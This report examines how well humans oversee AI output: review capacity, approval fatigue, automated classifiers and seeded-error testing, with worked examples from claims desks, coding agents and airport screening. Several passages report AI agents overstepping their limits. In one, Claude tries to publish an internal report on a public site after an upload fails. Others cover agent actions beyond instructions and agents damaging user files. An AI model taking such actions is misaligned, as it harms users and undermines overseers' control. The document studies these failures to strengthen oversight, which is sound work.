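If the new review takes nine minutes instead of six, it costs the desk $2 more per claim. On the riskiest fifth of claims, it would pay for itself if the detection rate rose by about three percentage points and false overrides stayed the same. Across all claims, the detection rate would have to rise by ten points. This combination of steps is untested, so the desk should compare it with the old screen on claims with known answers before adopting it.

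### Signs that staff are working around the review

Interviewees in Dissanayake and colleagues' study associated poor oversight with skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them and doing something else while the AI worked. One described long exchanges with an AI that consisted mostly of replies such as "yes" and "no". The amount of activity in a log or the length of a review therefore doesn't reliably show how carefully someone checked the work.

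Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes over time, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A company that has redesigned its screen can look for more specific signs, though each may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign in the records | Possible workaround | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers decide without opening the documents | They rely on the summary | The main screen already shows the key page |
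| Complex claims take no longer than simple ones | They make the same quick check on every claim | The complex claims turn on one clear fact |
| Many claims have the same reason or marked passage | They paste a stock answer | The claims depend on the same policy clause |
| First judgements take seconds and nearly always match the AI's | They see its answer elsewhere, perhaps in the name of the queue | The claims are easy |
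| Handlers usually switch to the AI's answer | Their first judgement is a placeholder | The AI is right in most disagreements |
| "The file does not show" becomes a common finding | They use it to skip the question | Customers are sending incomplete files |

A manager who sees these signs should read some of the affected files and ask the handlers how they do their reviews. The cause may be something that disciplining the handlers would not fix, such as a document viewer that takes a minute to load or a daily target that allows four minutes for a nine-minute review.

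## Matching AI output to human review capacity

When a daily target allows four minutes for a review that takes nine, the company usually has more cases than its reviewers can handle. A manager can check by comparing the time the cases need with the time the reviewers have.

### Calculating the load

Load is the review time needed divided by the review time available. The hypothetical claims desk needs 1,000 review hours a month for its 10,000 claims, and its nine reviewers have 1,080 hours between them, so the load is 93%.

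This leaves little spare capacity. If one reviewer is ill for a month, the desk has only 960 hours and ends the month with 400 claims waiting. If claims double and the staff stays the same, each claim can get only 3.2 minutes. Reviewers must then either let claims pile up, which shows in the company's figures on waiting times, or read each one for about half as long, which doesn't.

Claims can wait a long time even when the load is below 100%, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer who runs out of claims on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. A reviewer who falls behind has only spare capacity for catching up, so clearing an hour's backlog takes about five hours at a load of 80% and about 20 hours at 95%.

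The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times. If r is the load, the average wait before a review starts is:

**Average wait = r ÷ (1 − r) × average review time**

The wait is four times the review time at a load of 80% and 19 times at 95%. The table shows these waits in hours and minutes for six-minute reviews, along with the standard formula's result for nine reviewers who share one queue.

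| Load | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, nine reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 1 minute |
| 93% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes |

Sharing a queue helps because a claim waits only when all nine reviewers are busy. A desk loses some of that benefit if it sends each type of claim to its own specialist. Real waits are likely to be longer than these, since a storm can bring in hundreds of claims in a day. Above 100% of capacity, there is no stable average wait, and the backlog keeps growing until the company changes something.

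### A software company that doubled its output

Software development shows what can happen when AI raises the volume of work faster than a company adds reviewers. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use commercial AI coding tools without spending limits. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

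The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the typical pull request became longer.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
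| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests while the total tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. By these figures, the number of pull requests without comments from a human reviewer about quadrupled. Some silent approvals may still have followed a careful reading, particularly if an AI reviewer had already raised the minor points.

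The company's overall waiting times could have misled a manager. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from the first piece of work to completion, and that figure fell in early 2026. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human review, partly through automatic approval, and that its reviewers had not become faster.

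Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, even though people left fewer comments. After accounting for how busy developers were, the researchers also found them no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. The share of reverts can fall because the total number of pull requests rises. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Neither measure captures service failures, undiscovered bugs or code that has become harder to maintain. The study covers a single company with unusually generous AI budgets, and it reports the review figures as trends, without a comparison group. It gives strong evidence that human review became thinner at this company,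 but much weaker evidence that this did no harm.

### What repeated approvals do to attention

Approval fatigue adds to the shortage of time. Coding agents provide some of the most direct evidence, because many ask the user's permission before each command.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported an experiment on this in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

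Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier allows or blocks each action, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. However, most individual commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate for plans is weak evidence of whether they would notice a danger in one.

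The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate among working developers. Anthropic sells the product that did better in its own comparison. The testers were not working on their own code, so mistakes had no consequences for them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who clicked through 50 requests before seeing it may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live production systems.

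Reports of damage also suggest that people stop reading approval requests or stop receiving them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent was running with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

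People do not necessarily judge requests better when there are fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

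Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For another group, an AI model approved the routine actions and sent participants only ten, including all seven that went too far. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with eight in the first group, but blocked only 53.9% of the seven. Each session involved only about two minutes of decisions, so fatigue had little time to build up. Fewer requests might help more over a full working day.

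A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options of letting the assistant go ahead, making it ask first or forbidding the action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything individually. Yan added some members of this group later without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, if a company writes "ask a manager" into most of its rules, its managers will have to make those decisions later, and the decisions will be no easier.

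### When checking everything is less safe

If attention declines with use, each unnecessary request makes reviewers more likely to miss a later, important one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. An automated guard scores the risk of each of 125 actions by a coding agent, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews would catch a dangerous action only half the time by the 50th review.

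A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't send it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending the reviewer more actions reduces the first risk but increases the second. In the simulation, the safest setting always sent the reviewer fewer than all of the actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
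|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, and the result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed. Unlike real reviewers, the simulated one makes no mistakes at first and can't recover by taking a break. The actions were also deliberately difficult, and a single person decided which were dangerous, so the percentages don't show how often real reviewers would miss something.

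As with routing by risk, the benefit depends on scores that identify the riskier cases. If the scores were random, reviewing everything would be safest even in this simulation, because a tired reviewer still catches one in five dangerous actions.

Suppose reviewers at the invented claims desk check only the riskiest fifth of claims and catch 60% of the 280 errors there. They correct 168 of the month's 400 errors. Checking all 10,000 claims would correct more than that only if their detection rate stayed above 42%. The desk could find out which arrangement corrects more errors by measuring the detection rate at both workloads, without any theory of fatigue.

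### Comparing the remedies

A company with too much to review can reduce the review work, do it faster, add reviewers or slow down the AI. The table shows the effect of several remedies, each applied separately to the invented claims desk, which starts with a load of 93%.

| Remedy | New load | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One decision that covers 1,000 similar claims | 83% | A mistake affects all 1,000 |
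| An automated pre-check that saves one minute per claim | 77% | Reviewers may stop looking at whatever it covers |
| Rotation, with a tenth of review hours going to other work | 103% | The desk needs another reviewer to make up the time |
| A tenth reviewer | 83% | Pay, recruitment and training |
| A cap of 8,640 claims a month | 80% | The other 1,360 claims wait |

Fewer, larger approvals suit work in which many small steps serve one purpose. After a storm, an insurer could decide once whether its policy covers food that spoiled in a power cut, instead of having a handler decide this again for every customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. In their responses, Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity named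 approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

A person who approves a plan has not approved what the AI does if the plan fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Approval of the original plan would not have covered that fallback, so larger approvals need firm limits on what the AI may do without asking again. They also take longer to examine, so an insurer that replaced ten short reviews with one long document would have gained nothing if it allowed the same six minutes for it.

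Automated pre-checks can remove work that needs no judgement, such as finding missing documents. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. When asked which organisational and workflow measures had helped most, developers most often chose an expectation that code authors check their own work, with or without AI, before sending it to a colleague, closely followed by giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. Both measures move effort back to the person who asked the AI for the work.

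AI tools for reviewers had a less clear effect. Most developers in the survey said AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the longest queues may be most likely to adopt the tools. The survey recorded what developers believed had helped, so it can't show that any of these measures catches more errors.

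Rotation addresses fatigue rather than a shortage of hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. As the table shows, a desk already close to full capacity falls behind if it rotates staff without also hiring. A company that can't hire could free the time by dropping some less valuable reviews.

Hiring is the most direct remedy and also lets the desk cope with absences. At the desk's review cost of $40 an hour, a tenth reviewer costs about $4,800 a month. But if the AI doubled the number of cases, the desk would need 18 reviewers to return to its present load, all able to decide a claim themselves. A company that expects AI to cut staff costs is unlikely to plan for this, so its business case should include the cost of reviewing the extra output.

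Of these remedies, only a cap on AI output guarantees that the review load stays below a chosen level. A software team could stop its agents from submitting more changes once 20 are waiting. Open-source projects, which rely largely on volunteer reviewers, have begun to set conditions for AI-written contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Most of these policies allowed AI-assisted work, but 74% required a human to be involved. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted each AI-written change to have a limited scope, evidence that it works and a person who would answer for it.

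A cap suits work that a company generates itself, such as software changes or marketing emails, much better than work that customers send in. An insurer can't cap incoming claims, because customers decide when to file them. It can limit how many the AI handles and have staff process the rest, but this helps only if it still has the staff to do so.

These remedies work best together and in the right order. The desk could first use a pre-check and common decisions to reduce the work, then calculate how many reviewers the remaining claims need. If it can't afford them, it has to check fewer claims or process fewer with AI. He and colleagues recommend that software companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Otherwise, reviewers under pressure will decide for themselves which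 changes to let through unchecked.

### Should software give the approval?

Some companies have gone further and removed people from approval. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans. They also cite guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project that require a person to review every change.

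The main argument for using software to review AI actions is that people review badly when they have too much to approve. Besides its experiment, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

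Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. Anthropic says that auto mode improves on having no approvals, but is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, auto mode's classifier let 17% of the actions through. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit deleting its history.

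Approving a command is a narrower task than judging whether a piece of work is correct. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on changes that had introduced bugs which people later confirmed. On open-source code, the best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments. About five months before, a model from the same developer had identified 47.7%.

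The best AI reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. Since the original review had not stopped these bugs, the result suggests that AI can catch many errors that human reviewers miss. It doesn't show that AI could replace them, because the test had no human reviewers working under the same conditions and its main score didn't count false alarms. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, and their performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks.

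Replacing the reviewer also removes a way for people to learn what the company's systems do. For this reason, some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to automate review fully. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, work on that part stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that this would prevent errors, but it would take far fewer hours than reading everything.

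Supporters of automation often compare software with a tired person clicking through requests, while opponents compare it with a careful expert who has enough time. A company needs to compare it with the review that its own staff provide at their actual workload. For frequent actions that are easy to reverse, software may well be better because it doesn't tire. For rare and expensive actions, the company can give a person enough time to examine each case. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, software can prepare the review but can't replace the person.

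Automating approvals still leaves some work for people. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so someone who understands what the agent was doing has to be available. An insurer would also need handlers for the claims that its software did not approve, which would tend to be harder than average and take more than six minutes each.

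Turan distinguishes decisions whose answers can eventually be verified, such as whether a bank transaction was fraudulent, from those that depend on how much risk people will accept. For the first kind, a company can test both people and software for accuracy and use whichever does better. The second kind is harder to hand over to software. When Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in different roles, a "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of them safe and a "cautious" one only 45. Managers can't use an accuracy test to choose between these attitudes, so they would have to decide which one the company should adopt before letting software approve anything on their behalf.

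## Testing whether the review works

Suppose that reviewers at the invented claims desk override 4.3% of the AI's recommendations, and a few months later only 2.1%. The AI may have improved. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations, an AI error rate of 0.14% would produce the new figure. But the override rate would also be 2.1% if the AI were still wrong on 4% of claims and reviewers now caught only 40% of its errors and wrongly changed 0.5% of its correct recommendations.

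An approval or override rate depends on both the AI and the reviewers, so it cannot show which of them has changed. To find out, the company needs to measure the detection rate and the false override rate on cases with known answers. The table compares the desk before and after its reviewers changed, with the AI's error rate at 4% both times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
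| False override rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Override rate | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| AI errors missed per month | 160 | 240 |
| Correct recommendations wrongly changed per month | 192 | 48 |
| Residual error rate | 3.52% | 2.88% |
| Value of one review | $4.16 | $3.04 |

Fewer claims now leave the desk with a wrong decision, but the desk is $11,200 a month worse off. It misses more errors, which cost $500 each, and makes fewer false overrides, which cost $200 each. A manager who tracked only the residual error rate would have reported an improvement.

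### Ability and readiness to approve

Reviewers may catch fewer errors because they have become worse at recognising them or more willing to approve. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. In a claims review, the signal is an AI error, so rejecting a wrong recommendation is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

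**Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**Criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes −2.05. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and it is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion measures how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting, so a reviewer with a higher criterion approves more readily.

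At the claims desk, d′ is about 2.3 both before and after the change, while c rises from 0.90 to 1.41. The reviewers can spot errors as well as before, but they now approve more readily, so training them in policy wording would address the wrong problem. Their manager should check whether the cause is a new target, a longer queue or a recent case in which someone got into trouble for a mistaken objection.

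A higher criterion is not always a mistake. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, the best criterion depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. With the symbols used earlier for the value of a review, it is:

**Best c = ln[(1 − p)·M ÷ (p·L)] ÷ d′**

This gives 0.98 for all the desk's claims, 0.39 for the riskiest fifth and 1.42 for the rest. The reviewers' new criterion is therefore almost ideal for low-risk claims and far too lenient for risky ones.

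*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of people taking AI advice. A tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The model treats correct advice as the signal, so a negative c means more acceptance. Comparing published values of c requires checking whether a negative value means more or less acceptance in each paper.

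A reviewer's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, can change while their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the shift was largest among those who also saw an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

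Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. They base this on finding that knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the conclusion may not hold for experienced claims handlers.

The formulas also assume that the evidence for correct and wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. If that is false, d′ can appear to change when only the criterion has moved. CASRA (2019), a Swiss centre for security research, reported on a study of 124 airport security officers that compared d′ with two alternative measures. A company can guard against the problem by always reporting the detection and false override rates alongside d′.

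### Running a seeded-error test

The desk can recheck its 432 monthly overrides and find the 192 that were mistaken. The 160 errors that reviewers missed are harder to find because they are among 9,568 approvals. Seeded errors solve this problem because the company knows the right answer before the reviewer sees the case.

Good seeded errors come from real AI mistakes found through appeals, audits and second reviews. Someone who knows the policy should confirm that the recommendation is wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show it. The mix of errors also affects the measured detection rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of clerical slips and 30% of misread policy clauses. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 55%, but if four out of five real errors are misread clauses, the rate in real work is 40%. A test built from past mistakes also leaves out the kinds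 of error that nobody has noticed yet.

The test also needs control cases, prepared in the same way, in which the AI is right. Without them, reviewers could learn to reject anything that looks prepared.

Seeded cases must not affect real customers. The software should record the reviewer's decision and withdraw the case before it triggers a payment or a letter. If the case is an altered copy of a real claim, the original should go through the normal process without delay, and the copy should carry an invented name and account number. The company should also exclude seeded cases from its claims statistics and the AI's training data. Someone outside the desk can check each evening that the software has withdrawn every seeded case. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the test harms neither their work nor the people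 whose cases they handle.

The number of seeded errors the desk needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If reviewers catch 48 of 60, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

Seeding sixty errors a month would give each reviewer about seven and add six hours of work across the whole desk, plus the time for the controls. That number is enough to notice a collapse in detection, but the desk would need about 100 seeded errors in each period it compares to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 40%. Confirming a fall in false overrides from 2% to 0.5% would take around 860 correct cases per period, so rechecking real overrides is a more practical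 way to measure that rate.

### Projected threats at airports

Airport security has long used seeded errors, a method it calls threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Schwaninger and Wales say the principle predates airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

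Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and each time they reported a threat, it immediately showed them whether the threat was projected. If it was, they examined the bag again without the added image.

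Buser and colleagues first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images in half a year, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

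They then compared these scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better on the real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that a seeded test can measure the skill it is meant to, although it comes from one airport and a visual task.

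The scores were less reliable as absolute figures. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projected images to find 90% of real threats. They also cite research in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

Scores rose over the four years, but the study could not establish whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test distinguished less well between them. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The data also lacked usable false alarm rates, so nobody could calculate the screeners' d′ or c. Systems that show whole prepared bags avoid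 this problem because they can include bags without a threat. An insurer can avoid it too by preparing whole claim files, including the controls.

Seeded tests can also show when attention declines. CASRA (2018) describes a study of projected images at checkpoints in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. An insurer could compare the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch early in a shift with the share they catch late.

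Projected threats are also meant to improve performance by making threats less rare, so measurements made with them slightly overstate normal performance. If the claims desk gave each reviewer 36 seeded errors a month, enough to reach 214 in half a year, the share of wrong recommendations in the queue would rise from 4% to 7%, and reviewers might catch more errors than they would without the test. Sixty seeded errors a month across the whole desk would raise the share only to 4.6%.

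### Checking real decisions

A blind second review tests the same people on real errors. A second reviewer decides a random sample of cases without knowing the first reviewer's decisions, and a third settles any disagreement. The second reviewer should also not see the AI's recommendation, because it may mislead both reviewers in the same way, and their agreement would then look like confirmation that the decision was correct.

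Agreement rates can also mislead, because two reviewers who each approved 96% of claims at random would agree 92% of the time. A more useful figure is the share of confirmed errors found by the second reviewer that the first reviewer had also caught. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks 200 claims from the desk's riskiest fifth, and these contain 28 AI errors. The second reviewer finds 17 of the errors, and the first reviewer had caught 10 of those 17. This gives an estimated detection rate of 59%, with an interval from about 36% to 78%, so the desk would have to combine several months of results to narrow it. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

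The EDPS suggests sampling a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Fully reviewing 10% of claims again would take the claims desk 100 hours a month, and it has only 80 to spare. Reviewing a smaller sample weighted towards risky claims would catch more errors per hour, but the sample would still need to include some low-risk claims.

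Records of how reviewers work can help the desk choose which cases to review again. The desk should time some careful reviews of short and long files and compare each reviewer's times with those. If a reviewer spends three minutes on a five-page file and three minutes on a 50-page file, a second reviewer should look at some of that reviewer's long files. Average review time is of little use, because an average of six minutes per claim could mean six minutes on every claim or two minutes on most and half an hour on a few.

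The desk could test silent approvals in the same way, by drawing one sample from approvals with a comment and another from those without, and comparing how many missed errors each contains. Both samples should cover the same type of claim, since people comment more on difficult cases. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output had grown while human review comments per line of code had fallen, with far lower rates for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comment counts like these show where review may have become less thorough, but not how many errors got through. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point about how often people intervene in an AI's work, since someone can keep correcting failures without understanding what the AI produced.

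Later outcomes such as successful appeals, reopened claims, recovered overpayments and complaints to a regulator reveal errors that every reviewer missed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for retrospectives in which an organisation traces each defect back and records how serious it was, how long it took to surface, and how much human and automated review it had received. An insurer could do this for every claim it has to correct. But the results arrive months after the decisions, and by then a reviewer may have left or the vendor may have replaced the model.

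### What an auditor accepts as evidence

Financial auditors have long had a similar problem in judging whether management review controls work. In these controls, a manager examines figures or reports for signs of error. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reported in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that auditors often failed to test them sufficiently. Its inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion on internal control in 46 of 309 audits, a figure that covers all types of control.

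According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US auditors, checking that someone signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. Asking management whether the review works is not enough either. Auditors look at how the reviewer identified and investigated significant differences, and what they concluded. They also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, how often the review takes place, and the information it uses.

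These rules concern financial reporting, but an insurer can apply the same reasoning to claims. For the burst-pipe claim, useful evidence would include the passage the handler marked, the provisional decision, the reason for the final one, and what happened after any disagreement with the AI. An auditor could then repeat the review from the file. The PCAOB also criticised auditors for not testing the system-generated reports that important controls depend on. Reviewers cannot catch errors in claims they never receive, so the equivalent test at a claims desk would be to check that every claim that should have reached the review queue did so.

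COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) extends this approach to AI. COSO is a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations, and its control framework is voluntary. The guidance distinguishes cases where management relies on AI output as evidence that a financial control works from cases where it does not. For example, when AI software matches accounting entries to documents, the company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries by looking only at the software's output, but not if the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the result.

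When a company relies on the AI, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. COSO also recommends separating the people who configure the AI from those who review its output. Without that separation, a manager could clear a backlog by lowering the confidence score at which the software pays claims without review.

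COSO's suggested metrics include override and reversal rates, which have the ambiguity described above. But COSO also recommends simulated adversarial exercises and periodic evaluations of how effectively people operate a control. A seeded-error test would fit both recommendations, and its results would give an auditor better evidence of whether the review works than a year of signatures.

A company may not know that it is relying on AI. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports audit firms' warnings about "invisible AI" in everyday finance software, which affects how work is reviewed and what the evidence looks like. For example, if a handler's document viewer starts to summarise files automatically, the handler's review changes without any change to the procedure.

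### Surveillance, gaming and easy tests

Mitchell and colleagues' concern about workplace surveillance applies to these tests too. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on projected images, and the EU requires extra training for those below a threshold. If reviewers see few seeded errors, rewards and penalties based on their scores would be close to random. Suppose nine equally good reviewers each have an 80% chance of catching any seeded error, and each sees seven in a month. There is a 76% chance that at least one of them catches four or fewer, and a manager could then discipline a reviewer who was as good as the others but unlucky.

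The desk should therefore report results for the whole team unless it has enough cases to judge individuals. It should tell staff that seeded cases exist, what it records and who can see the results. Individual feedback can still be useful, because reviewers otherwise rarely learn what they missed. A trainer can give it privately, without passing a ranking to the person who sets the reviewers' pay.

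Reviewers can also game the test. They may warn each other about a seeded case, recognise invented customers by some detail in the file, or reject anything unusual. Controls expose reviewers who reject anything unusual, and random timing and fresh cases make the other two tactics harder. Feedback can also mislead honest reviewers. Airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat, which Buser and colleagues give as one reason why airports still need covert tests. Immediate feedback could have a similar effect at a claims desk, so it may be better to give it at the end of the day. Managers also have a reason to game the test, because easy seeded errors make their department look good, so someone who does not answer for the desk's results should choose the cases.

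The objection that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones is well founded, given the difference between projected images and covert tests. It weakens any claim about the percentage of real errors that reviewers catch, but it matters less for comparing two screen designs or following one team over time. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of representative items and an allowance for each item's difficulty. A company can also compare its seeded results with blind second reviews of real claims. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 50% of the real ones that a second reviewer finds, the seeded cases need to be harder.

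### Acting on the results

The company should decide what it will do about a bad result before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be easy to find a reason to wait for another month's figures. COSO recommends explicit triggers for retraining the AI, reconfiguring it or returning to an earlier version. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI developers with a similar commitment, under which a pattern of failed audits would suspend a team's authority to release its work and require it to withdraw affected releases.

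A trigger should take account of uncertainty. If the desk requires reviewers to catch at least 70% of errors and they catch 48 out of 60, the desk should collect more cases, because the interval extends down to 68%. If they catch 30 out of 60, the whole interval lies below 70% and the desk should act.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss an error with or without the AI's recommendation | They lack knowledge, or the file lacks evidence | Retrain them, or add the evidence |
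| Reviewers catch it alone but miss it after seeing the recommendation | Automation bias | Redesign the screen or procedure |
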